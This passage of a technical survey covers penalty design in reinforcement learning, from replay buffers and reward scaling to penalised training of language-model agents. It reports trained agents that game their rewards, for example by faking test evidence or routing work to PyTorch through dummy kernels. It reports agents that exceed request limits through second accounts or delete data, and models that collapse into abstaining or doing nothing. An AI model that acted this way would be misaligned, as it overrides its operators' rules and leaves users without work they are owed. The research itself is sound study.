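A critic can also lose what it learned about violations. Networks often get worse at what they learned from old data as they train on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Many algorithms limit this with a replay buffer, a store of recent experience that they sample for training. But suppose the buffer holds the robot's last 10,000 shifts. At a violation rate of 1%, about 100 of them include a violation. If the rate falls to 1 in 20,000, the buffer contains no violations about 61% of the time.

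*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the cycle with DQN, an early deep version of Q-learning. In one toy game, the player earns more for standing higher on a hill but dies by walking off the top. DQN quickly learned to stay safe, but with further training its policy collapsed into always walking uphill.

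Their remedy was a separate "fear" network $F$ that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and the dangerous ones never leave its memory. The Q-learning target becomes

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. With it, every agent in the hill game eventually stopped dying. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents scored more but lost lives about as often as before. Simply showing DQN more catastrophic states didn't help, which suggests that the warning has to start some distance before the catastrophe.

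Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in the danger zone, adding the fear penalty lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. This loss is small when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, but with the hill game's $\lambda = 40$, even $\varepsilon = 1\%$ allows a loss of 0.4.

*Trial without Error* (2017) tested forgetting more directly in the game Pong. The penalty for a catastrophic action exceeded the best possible score by 46 points. A separate classifier blocked such actions, so the researchers counted attempts. While training continued, the agent made 0.012 attempts per episode, or 0.079 if it always took its most likely action. With the learning rate set to zero, these rates fell to 0.003 and 0. Random exploration can't explain the 0.079 rate, because the agent wasn't choosing actions at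 random. But a learning rate of zero stops all changes to the network, so the test doesn't separate forgetting from ordinary noise in the updates.

Replaying old failures has had mixed results. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018), researchers restarted some episodes from states that had led to a crash. The value function changed and the agent moved more cautiously, but its average reward didn't improve. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021) found that intrinsic fear made agents overly conservative, because the method labels every state shortly before a failure as dangerous, even if the agent could have recovered. On one navigation task, the agent trained with intrinsic fear failed many times while learning.

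Recent work still relies on stored failures. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, store safe and unsafe experience in separate buffers and mix the two in a fixed proportion in every training batch. Their simulated four-legged robots fell less often than those trained by standard methods, though the main experiments don't show how much the buffers contributed.

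Experiments with changing tasks show the role of the replay buffer more clearly. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated car learned four types of parking in turn. SAC kept its earlier skills as long as enough samples of them remained in its million-step buffer. PPO, which trains only on fresh data, lost them after the task changed. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found that adding replay to PPO reduced forgetting but led to more safety violations than dedicated safe-learning methods, and to the lowest final reward.

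A small example in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) shows why a larger penalty can't make up for a violation that the learned model has missed. A safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and an unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. If the model predicts a cost of 0 for both, the unsafe action scores 1 and the safe one scores 0, whatever weight the cost receives. Real violations can then raise the weight indefinitely without changing which action is chosen.

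### Shrinking the penalty without losing it

Engineers often rescale rewards or targets to keep large values from destabilising the network. Some of these methods change the trade-off between parcels and violations. Take the robot's two plans at $M = 100$. Going round always earns 0.5, while the fast plan earns 1 unless it ends in a violation. The table gives the share of the target range that parcel scores occupy, and the violation rate at which the two plans tie:

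| Method | Range left for parcels | Violation rate at the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the original scores | 1% | 0.5% |
| PopArt | 1% | 0.5% |
| Symlog with squared error | 13% | 5.4% |
| Categorical loss, lowest bin at −10 | 9% | 4.5% |
| Clipping the shift's score at −1 | 50% | 25% |
| Separate critics | 100% | 0.5% |

Clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. The original DQN agents for Atari clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. When rewards arrive step by step, clipping can make a violating plan score higher than a compliant one. If the robot earned 1 point for each of 50 parcels and lost 100 for entering the walkway, the fast plan with a violation would score −50, against 25 for going round. Clipping would reduce the penalty to 1, so the fast plan would score 49, more than going round. Clipping also erases differences among task rewards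 above the upper limit and among penalties below the lower one.

Limiting the influence of large errors has a similar effect. The Huber loss grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones. For a plan that earns 0.5 on 99% of shifts and violates on the rest, the prediction that minimizes this loss with a threshold of 1 is 0.49 whether $M$ is 10 or 100, even though the true average at $M = 100$ is about −0.5.

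PopArt, which Hado van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016, tracks the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets and trains the network on $(y-\mu)/\sigma$. Whenever $\mu$ or $\sigma$ changes, it adjusts the last layer so that the predictions in original units stay the same. This preserves every ordering but doesn't enlarge the differences between compliant outcomes relative to the jump. If 1% of shifts violate, $\sigma$ is about 10, so the full range of parcel scores spans a tenth of a standard deviation. Violations also keep their 99.8% share of the loss, since all errors shrink by the same factor. When violations stop, $\sigma$ falls to 0.5 or less and the parcels become easier to distinguish, but the next violation is then at least 200 standard deviations from the mean. Dividing by a fixed constant also preserves the order, but it loses resolution, which Zhou and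 colleagues blamed for weaker results with many reward tiers.

Subtracting a mean from the reward at each step, rather than from the critic's targets, can change the task because it alters how much an agent gains by prolonging an episode. *Calibration-risk routing for controlled world-model adaptation* (2026) avoids this by adjusting only the scale. It also keeps the violation penalty at zero for the first half of online training and then raises it steadily to 10, applying the current penalty to old experience as well as new.

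The symlog transform compresses large values of either sign:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(1+|x|).$$

The transform turns −100 into −4.6, 0.5 into 0.41 and 1 into 0.69. Individual outcomes keep their order, and compliant ones remain easy to tell apart, but averages can change order. With a violation rate of 1%, the fast plan has an expected return of −0.01, well below 0.5. A critic that fits the transformed scores by squared error predicts their average, 0.64, which converts back to 0.90 and makes the fast plan look better.

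A categorical critic avoids this distortion if it averages in the original units. It predicts a probability for each of a series of value bins and trains on cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Each sample has a bounded effect on the bin scores however large the penalty is, so rare violations no longer dominate the updates. The bins must reach $-M$, or the penalty is cut off as in clipping. They must also be narrow enough near the top to distinguish parcel scores. With 51 evenly spaced bins from −100 to 1, all of these scores fall between the top two. Interpolation can preserve their differences, but an error of half a percentage point in the probability of the lowest bin shifts the prediction by about 0.5.

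Training separate critics removes $M$ from their targets. One predicts the fraction of parcels delivered and the other predicts the probability of a violation, so both have targets between 0 and 1. If the agent combines the predictions into a single score, $M$ multiplies any error in the predicted probability, and an error of half a percentage point again changes the score as much as delivering half the parcels.

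The violation critic also tends to underestimate cost, because choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost favours actions whose predictions are too low. If two actions each have a true violation probability of 5% and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the lower prediction averages 3.9%. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the critics' predictions in two constrained methods with average costs over 1,000 episodes and found consistent underestimates during training. They store recent unsafe states and add a cost to states that resemble them, which reduced violations without much loss of reward.

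*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why the bias matters more for costs than for rewards. A reward critic can misestimate the value of every action without harm as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but a constrained method compares the predicted cost with a fixed limit. The paper's method therefore trains several cost critics and uses an upper estimate of the cost, which rules out some safe policies. An agent that ranks plans by violation risk before considering parcels has no $M$ to magnify the errors, but a small error in the predicted risk can still change which plan it chooses.

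## Why do large penalties make agents explore less or stop acting?

An agent learns only from the episodes it collects, and a large penalty changes which episodes those are. Early violations can make the agent avoid a task before it has earned any reward from it. Random exploration can make routes near a boundary score badly, even if a less random policy could use them safely. Doing nothing can also become a local optimum, meaning a policy that every small change makes worse.

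### Violations before deliveries

An untrained warehouse robot can wander into the walkway by accident, but delivering parcels takes skill. Suppose compliant shifts earn $x$ on average and a fraction $q$ of shifts end in a violation. Moving then beats standing at the charger only if

$$(1-q)\,x - qM > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{x}{x+M}.$$

At $M = 10$, a robot that delivers every parcel can violate on up to 9% of shifts before moving has a negative average reward. For a beginner that delivers only 2% of parcels, the limit is 0.2%. If the beginner violates on 30% of shifts, its average reward for moving is about −3, so training makes moving less likely. That average would be positive only if $M$ were below about 0.05. A penalty that small is far too weak to make the robot comply once it is trained, because the best plan is compliant only when $M$ exceeds 0.5.

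Methods that learn action values have the same problem. Suppose the robot starts with a value of 0 for leaving the charger, and each attempt moves that value a tenth of the way towards the latest score. One violation at $M = 10$ lowers the value to −1, and the robot then needs seven perfect shifts to bring it back above 0. At $M = 100$ it needs 23. If the robot tries its lower-rated option on 5% of shifts, seven attempts take about 140 shifts and 23 take about 460, and another violation would undo the progress.

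### Exploration noise near a boundary

The standard illustration of the second problem is cliff walking, from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. An agent crosses a grid of four rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, but stepping onto a cliff square gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top row takes 17. On 10% of steps, the agent moves in a random direction.

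The textbook compares two algorithms that differ only in their targets:

$$\text{SARSA: } r + \gamma Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s', a).$$

SARSA updates its value estimates using the action $a'$ that the agent takes next, even if it is random, while Q-learning uses the best available action. On each square beside the cliff, the agent has a 2.5% chance of a random step over the edge, so the expected penalty is 2.5 points. Over ten such squares, it falls on roughly 22% of crossings. These falls lower SARSA's value estimates for the squares beside the cliff, so it learns the longer route. Q-learning learns the shortest route but collects less reward during training because the agent keeps falling while it explores. If exploration gradually fades to zero, both algorithms settle on the shortest route.

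SARSA's caution is correct for an agent that will keep making random moves. It becomes a problem when the randomness is temporary and the agent never revisits what it learned during that time. Like SARSA, policy-gradient methods such as PPO evaluate the policy with its randomness included.

Suppose the warehouse robot can double its deliveries from 0.5 to 1 by using a passage that runs 20 cm from the walkway. Its random steering error has a standard deviation of 10 cm, so it violates on 2.3% of the shifts when it uses the passage. At $M = 10$, using the passage still gives an average reward of 0.75, but at $M = 100$ the average is −1.3, so the robot learns to go around. If the standard deviation later fell to 5 cm, the average would be 0.997 even at $M = 100$, but by then the robot may have stopped trying the passage.

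### When doing nothing is safe

Even without a misleading estimate, an idle action that always scores 0 can hold an agent in place. Let $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ be the probability that the robot leaves its charger, and $m$ its average return when it does. Then

$$J = p\,m, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dv} = p(1-p)\,m.$$

While $m$ is negative, every update lowers $p$. Practice could make $m$ positive, but the robot practises on only a fraction $p$ of shifts. The gradient also shrinks as $p$ falls, as the gradient for violations did. A robot that has nearly stopped moving therefore returns to work slowly, even after moving becomes worthwhile. This is the inaction trap, in which a policy avoids penalties by doing nothing useful. Language-model agents can fall into it too.

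One solution is to penalize idleness. If an idle shift scored −3.5 points, moving would be better even for the beginner that averages −3. The gap would shrink only from 10 to 6.5, so the reward would still be penalty-dominated. But the robot could avoid the idleness penalty by circling near its charger without delivering anything.

### Penalty sweeps in simulated control

Three studies from 2021 to 2024, now mostly of historical interest, varied a penalty weight in simulated control tasks. Only one of them used a fixed penalty for each violation.

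In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, with limits on its position, speed and tilt. The drone earned up to 1 point per step for staying near the reference path and lost a fixed penalty on each step that broke a limit. They trained PPO five times at each setting. For the final scores, a safety filter corrected any action that would have led to a violation.

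| Penalty per violating step | Training steps in violation | Final return (maximum 250) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8% | 200.2 |
| 0.01 | 78.0% | 208.3 |
| 0.1 | 67.0% | 210.3 |
| 1 | 74.5% | 199.1 |

The task made compliance hard, because the permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure of eight that the drone had to follow. Violations fell as the penalty rose to 0.1, but were higher again at 1. That increase may be noise, because it is smaller than the standard deviation at a penalty of 1 (9.9 percentage points). Above 1, training did not converge. A penalty of 1 is also the point at which every violating step scores 0 or less while every compliant step scores above 0.

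In a second setup, with a more detailed simulator and a simpler flight path, raising the penalty from 0 to 1 cut training violations from 47.7% to 14.3%, so the first result doesn't generalise even to the same team's other experiment. The researchers also ran the safety filter during training, started episodes from safe states and penalised the size of the filter's corrections. Violations then fell to about 0.2% of steps, and the drone still learned with a penalty weight of 100. This is consistent with early violations being part of the problem, although a penalty on corrections is a different and smoother signal.

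In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) used a penalty that directly discourages exploration. Their agent planned with a learned model of the environment and added a multiple of the model's uncertainty to each predicted cost. They tested multiples of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 on a running robot with a speed limit and a racing car that must never skid. The two lowest multiples led to high costs and many violations, while a multiple of 10 prevented the agent from learning the task in both environments. An adaptive multiple gave a better balance than any fixed one.

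In one of the paper's comparisons, an agent trained with PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its own penalty weight, stopped doing its task. It violated the no-skid rule in about 101 of its first 200 racing episodes, and the total was still about 101 after 1,000 episodes. The agent had learned to comply perfectly but had no useful driving skill. Its final return was −3.2, worse than the 3.9 that random actions earned. The paper's adaptive method reached a return of 21.7 with an average cost of 0.4, so an agent could keep the cost low without abandoning the task.

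Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, tested eight fixed penalty weights from 0.00001 to 100 on five simulated robots that had to move while keeping their average motor torque below a limit. Weights of 1 or more usually reduced violations but also reduced reward. Because the limit was on torque, the easiest way to comply was to apply less of it. No single weight suited every robot.

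With the largest penalty weights, violations on three of the robots fell quickly and then rose again. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to their training method, in which a population of policies gathered experience for a separate learner. The learner's reward included the penalty, but the population evolved on task reward alone and gradually filled the shared memory with behaviour that ignored the limit. The rise is therefore evidence about that method more than about penalties.

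Large penalty weights only slowed training in the grid experiments by Wolf and colleagues, perhaps because a nearly compliant agent risks little by trying new actions when the penalty shrinks near the limit.

### When penalties speed up exploration

Penalties can also make agents explore more. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) describes a 1993 result by Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons on Q-learning in deterministic tasks with a goal, where all value estimates start at 0. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, the agent has no guidance until it reaches the goal by chance, and the learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states $|S|$. If each step gives a reward of $-1$ instead, learning takes at most on the order of $|A||S|^2$ steps, where $|A|$ is the number of actions.

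The step penalty works because an initial estimate of 0 is optimistic when every real outcome is negative. When the agent tries an action, its estimated value drops below 0 and untried actions look better, so the agent searches systematically. Sowerby and colleagues reproduced the effect on a chain of 60 states, where the agent had to walk from one end to the other. A step penalty, with or without a reward at the goal, led to much faster learning than the goal reward alone.

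This doesn't contradict the other results, because a step penalty applies to everything the agent does before reaching the goal, including standing still. A violation penalty leaves the value of idling at 0, and the same optimism then works against exploration, because the values of actions that have been tried and punished fall below that. Step penalties can also lead an agent to end the episode with a violation, as in the obstacle example from Zhou and colleagues.

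A second experiment suggests that a moderately larger violation penalty can help. Sowerby and colleagues used an optimisation program to design a reward for a small grid with a goal, a lava square and slippery movement. The original reward was 1 for the goal, −1 for lava and −0.04 per step. Rescaled so that the goal is again worth 1, the new reward gives −1.63 for lava and −0.036 per step, so the main change is a larger lava penalty. Over 100,000 steps, Q-learning preferred the correct action 88,364 times, compared with 83,666 under the original reward. However, the grid is tiny, and a penalty of 1.63 is far smaller than the penalties of 10 or 100 that cause problems elsewhere.

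### When should a model decline to answer?

For a language model that answers questions, the idle action is "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-c$. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering pays when

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 at $c = 1$, 0.9 at $c = 9$ and 0.99 at $c = 99$. The calculation is the same as for the robot's break-even point, with $c$ in place of $M$. So abstaining is often the right response to a large penalty. Training has failed only if the model also abstains on questions above the threshold.

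*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, proposes using the formula in reverse. An evaluation would state a confidence target $t$ in its instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, shows how scoring by accuracy alone rewards unwarranted guessing.

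Telling a model about the penalty may not be enough to make it abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for an error. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. That led the researchers to put the penalty into training.

### Training with a penalty for errors

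This kind of training has worked well with a penalty of 1. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer factual questions using retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and the model abstained on the remaining 24%. When errors and abstentions both scored −1, the model answered more questions correctly (60.3%) but got 39.5% wrong and almost never abstained.

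Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. Values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 put the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%, and the models abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions. Abstention rose with the reward, as expected, and the models did not collapse into always answering or always abstaining. The paper concludes that 0 is best, but its main score also gives 0 for an abstention, which favours that setting.

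Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Without a penalty, about 15% of its answers were wrong. Penalties of 1 to 5 reduced this to below 2%, and the models abstained mainly on hard puzzles. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

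That final collapse was a failure of training, because a better policy was available. The model trained with an error penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 when scored with a penalty of 20, while always abstaining scores 0. The reward also deducted half the error penalty for badly formatted or overlong responses, which made a long attempt at a puzzle even riskier. A larger model did not collapse on harder maths problems with penalties up to 10. Its wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, and its abstentions rose to 34%.

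In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how a model can stop answering questions it usually gets right. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is $c = 9$, and the model is right 98% of the time on the easy half of its questions and 62% on the hard half. Answering earns an average of 0.8 on the easy half and −2.8 on the hard half, or −1 overall. The best policy answers only the easy half. But if the same parameters control abstention on both halves, the losses on hard questions also push the model to abstain on easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that this does not happen if each question has its own parameter.

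Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its original behaviour, but this may not keep the model answering. The penalty's effect on the probability of answering, $p$, is scaled by the same factor $p(1-p)$ as the reward gradient, so both weaken as the model stops answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from negative values towards 0, which looks like progress on a training chart. In tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took at most ten updates to stop answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered. The proofs assume simplified models and don't cover ordinary transformers.

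GRPO's normalisation also changes the threshold. When answers are so rare that a group contains at most one, that answer's advantage has the largest magnitude GRPO allows, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The size of the penalty then has no effect, and the threshold becomes 50%. At $c = 9$, answering a question that the model gets right 60% of the time loses 3 points on average, yet GRPO would train the model to answer it. Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, with a score that rewards accurate reports. The developer then applies the abstention threshold only at deployment.

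Whether a model gives up can also depend on how fast it improves. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, started with a model that solved 70.1% of a set of school maths problems. At that accuracy, always answering and always abstaining score the same when the penalty for an error is 2.34. At 1.25 times this penalty, the model needed an accuracy of only about 75% for answering to score better than abstaining. A small improvement was enough, and the trained model still answered 94% of problems. At four times the 2.34 penalty, it needed 90% accuracy, and it learned to abstain even on problems it had always solved.

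Bottman and Oblomkov tested the role of improvement more directly with logic problems that asked whether a statement follows from given rules. When it didn't, the model could falsely claim that it did and collect a guaranteed reward, or give the right answer with supporting work. The right answer earned a larger reward, but only if a checker accepted the work. In a control condition, the larger reward was given at random at the model's initial success rate, so getting better did not increase the model's reward. They set the average reward for an honest attempt at 95% of the guaranteed reward. All four runs with the checker dipped and then recovered, ending with the right answer on 68–85% of these problems, while all four control runs collapsed.

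The order of training also mattered. On harder logic problems, the model first trained with a reward that made honest attempts worthwhile, and the reward was then cut to 92% of the break-even level. In three runs, the model still answered correctly at least 67% of the time. Models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to 47% at most. These results support Knox and colleagues' suggestion to raise a penalty gradually to its true value.

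## What happens when language-model agents are trained with violation penalties?

A language-model agent runs commands, edits files and calls outside services, often over dozens of steps. It can therefore finish a job well but break a rule along the way, like the warehouse robot that cuts across the walkway.

### Tasks where breaking the rule pays

Shen built more than 800 tasks in which the instructions state a rule and the reward favours breaking it. In each task, some compliant run had to complete the job, and some violating run had to earn more than every compliant run. To prove that a violating run could do this, Shen calculated an upper bound on what any compliant run could earn, then executed a violating run that earned more. Shen counts a trained model's run as a "certified profitable violation" when it breaks the rule and earns more than the bound.

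In one family of tasks, the agent has computing jobs to finish. It can do some of the work locally and send the rest to an outside service (an API), and its instructions limit the number of requests. The agent can still exceed this limit, for instance through a second account, but a log counts every request. Extra requests get more jobs done, so the reward measures useful work accurately but ignores the limit.

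Shen trained two versions of Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO. One received only the task reward, while the other also lost 1 point on any run whose log contained a violation. In at least one workflow, the best compliant run earned 0.87 and a violating run earned 0.91, so any penalty above 0.04 would have reversed their order. The penalty of 1 was far above that threshold, but it was small enough to avoid most of the damage that a penalty of 10 does to the task signal within a GRPO group.

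The test used 24 API tasks in pairs that differed only in the request limit. Each model attempted every task twice under each limit:

| | Untrained | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight limit: any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Tight limit: certified profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Tight limit: work done (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Loose limit: work done (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

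Training on the task reward alone made the model better at the task and much more likely to exceed the limit. The model trained with the penalty kept most of that improvement when it was allowed more requests. Under the tight limit, it did barely more work than the untrained model, which suggests that much of the 0.908 for the model trained on task reward alone came from requests over the limit.

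The penalised model avoided the inaction trap. It reached the minimum goal in every run. In 93.8% of runs under the loose limit, it sent more requests than the tight limit would have allowed, compared with 68.8% for the untrained model. On one task, it sent 9 requests under the tight limit and 17 under the loose one, and its work score rose from 0.708 to 1.

Four of the 48 runs behind the 0% figure still broke the limit, but they didn't earn more than a compliant run could. Even if the runs were independent, finding no violations that earned more in 48 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Shen also trained only one model per condition, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ.

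In another family of tasks, the agent must repair a piece of software and publish test evidence, and the reward is based on the published report. An agent that takes the shortcut in these tasks skips the repair. After training on the task reward alone, the model broke the rules in all 48 runs under the strict conditions, and its score for actual repairs was 0.072. After training with the penalty, it broke no rules in 48 runs and scored 0.808.

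Shen also tested whether such conflicts matter when only a minority of training tasks contain them. After a short period of training with conflicts in 25% of the tasks, the model committed certified profitable violations in 18.8% of API runs, compared with 81.3% when every task had a conflict. Reducing the share of conflicts delayed the violations but did not prevent them, and after 128 updates the rate with the 25% mixture had reached 97.9%.

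### Transfer to new rules

Learned compliance carried over well to close variants of the training tasks. Shen tested the API models on new tasks with new limits (including a limit of zero) and reworded instructions. Out of 288 runs each, the untrained model committed 10 certified profitable violations, the model trained on task reward alone committed 135, and the penalised model committed 1. When the single limit became a separate limit for each account, the counts were 15, 75 and 3 out of 96. Counting violations of any kind, the penalised model still broke the new rule in 15 of those runs.

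Results were more mixed on unfamiliar workflows. In one, the agent prepares a release, and the owner changes the validation rule after the agent has a passing report. This invalidates the report, so the agent must test again before publishing. The untrained model finished without a violation in 67% of runs, the model trained on task reward alone in 53%, and the penalised model in 89%. When the workflow also included permissions that the owner revoked and later restored, the rates were 42%, 45% and 56% respectively.

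Shen mostly compares the penalised model with the one trained on task reward alone. Comparing it with the untrained model is a harder test of whether it learned anything new from the penalty. After training only on the repair tasks, the penalised model broke the limits of a resource-allocation task in 39 of 62 runs, the same number as the untrained model. The model trained on task reward alone broke them in 46. In that case, the penalty kept training from increasing violations but did not make the model more compliant than it was before training.

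### Why learned violations are hard to remove

A penalty works less well on a model that has already learned to violate. Shen took a model that had learned the shortcuts and continued training it with and without the penalty. On API tasks, the model broke the limit in 34 of 48 runs with the penalty and 44 without it. The model trained with the penalty from the start broke it in 4 of 48 runs, though on a somewhat different set of tasks.

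GRPO's group comparison may explain part of this. If every answer in a group breaks a rule, they all lose the same point, and the loss cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The update then favours whichever violation earned the most reward. Shen used groups of eight. At a violation rate of 92% (44 out of 48), about half of these groups contain no compliant answer, while at the untrained model's 27%, almost none do. The penalty can therefore affect more updates before the model learns to violate than after.

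### Penalising the action

Shen's penalty applies to the whole run, so a single violation penalizes every step. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) apply the penalty to the step that broke the rule. They intend the method for agents that make phone calls on someone's behalf, for example to settle a billing dispute with a bank. Such an agent must not call outside business hours or skip the bank's authentication. It can't learn these rules from a reward for settling the dispute, because breaking them often makes success more likely.

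In this method, a program checks each action against the situation just before it. The text that produced the action receives a penalty $-\lambda$ if the action breaks a rule, and a credit $+\beta$ if it fulfils an obligation, such as completing the authentication. The reward for the final outcome stays in a separate channel. The method normalises each channel on its own before adding them, so that a large penalty doesn't shrink the reward differences between successful and failed attempts.

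Li and Shi explain the benefit in terms of variance within a group. If $O$ is the outcome reward and $\Phi$ the score for the steps, the combined reward $R = O + \beta\Phi$ has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi).$$

When all attempts fail, or all succeed, $\mathrm{Var}(O)$ is zero and the outcome gives no training signal. Suppose four attempts to fix a bug all fail and one of them deletes a database. With a penalty of 1 for the deletion, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and −1, and the normalised advantages are about 0.58 for each of the first three attempts and −1.73 for the last. The model learns to avoid the deletion even though it never fixed the bug.

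A reward for partial progress can also supply variance, but only if the model sometimes makes partial progress. Li and Shi checked this on software repair, where the natural measure is the fraction of hidden tests that pass. None of 156 attempts by a 30-billion-parameter model passed any of those tests, so the measure would have added no variance. They argue that penalties are more dependable because untrained agents break rules often. But a penalty supplies variance only while some attempts in a group break the rule and others don't, so the variance disappears when violations become very rare or, as with Shen's shortcuts, nearly universal.

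They tested the penalty on TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent runs real shell commands inside isolated containers. The rules covered destructive actions such as deleting a directory tree. A 4-billion-parameter model gave these results over five training runs:

| | Outcome reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

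The difference in success is within the noise, and the penalised agent did more useful work per episode, so it did not avoid violations by stopping. But an agent that fails about nine times out of ten loses little by avoiding destructive commands. Shen's tasks are a harder test of whether a penalty can outweigh the reward from a shortcut, because the violation in those tasks always brings a reward.

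### The inaction trap without a task reward

Li and Shi also show how a penalty can stop an agent from working. They trained the 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. One version received a penalty for every step that produced an error and no reward for finishing a proof. Its success rate fell to roughly zero in all three runs, since a model can avoid the penalty by attempting nothing. When they added a reward for progress, two runs still collapsed and the third reached a 100% success rate. Three reward schemes without a penalty all kept learning.

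The penalty can become the only active training signal even when the reward formula includes a term for the task. If a model almost never succeeds, every attempt fails in nearly all its groups, so the outcome reward produces no advantages in those groups.

The choice of rule also affects whether training collapses. On a set of simulated airline customer-service tasks, general rules such as "confirm before calling" led to the same collapse within a few rounds of training, because the model could avoid every breach by never making the risky calls. Rules drawn from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not cause a collapse because following them helped to complete the task. Training with these rules still did no better than training on the outcome alone. The remaining difficulty was working out which permitted change the customer wanted, and no rule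 could check that.

From these experiments Li and Shi draw four design rules:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can check, and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant alternative.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes tries the compliant action early in training, and choose a target that is hard to game.

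The evidence for the fourth rule includes a task in which the agent had to read an access list and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the write failed without an error message. The model never read the list, even though its instructions included the rule, so training could not reinforce reading it. Every method that relied on reward alone had a success rate of zero. One scripted demonstration raised success to 100% on new instances.

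The full method combines the violation penalty with the credits and a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour. In simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, nearly all episodes were free of violations, but only when training included both additions. The penalty without them did not reliably produce agents that were both compliant and successful. Li and Shi wrote the rules by hand and have not tested the method on live phone calls. They also report that the theorem-proving results varied widely between runs.

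### Withholding the reward instead

A designer can also make the task reward conditional on a validity check. Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, did this for a model that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. The model had to write them in a language called Triton. Models often cheat at this by adding a dummy kernel and leaving the real calculation to PyTorch, a standard software library. The program then gives the right answers and passes its tests. The reward for correctness was therefore a product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

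$$R = \text{valid} \times \text{correct}.$$

A cheating program scores 0 however many tests it passes. A weighted sum would need careful tuning to rank a cheating program that passes the tests below an honest attempt that fails them. If correct answers earned 0.7 and validity 0.3, the cheating program would score 0.7 and the honest attempt 0.3. The honest attempt would score higher only if validity carried more weight than correctness.

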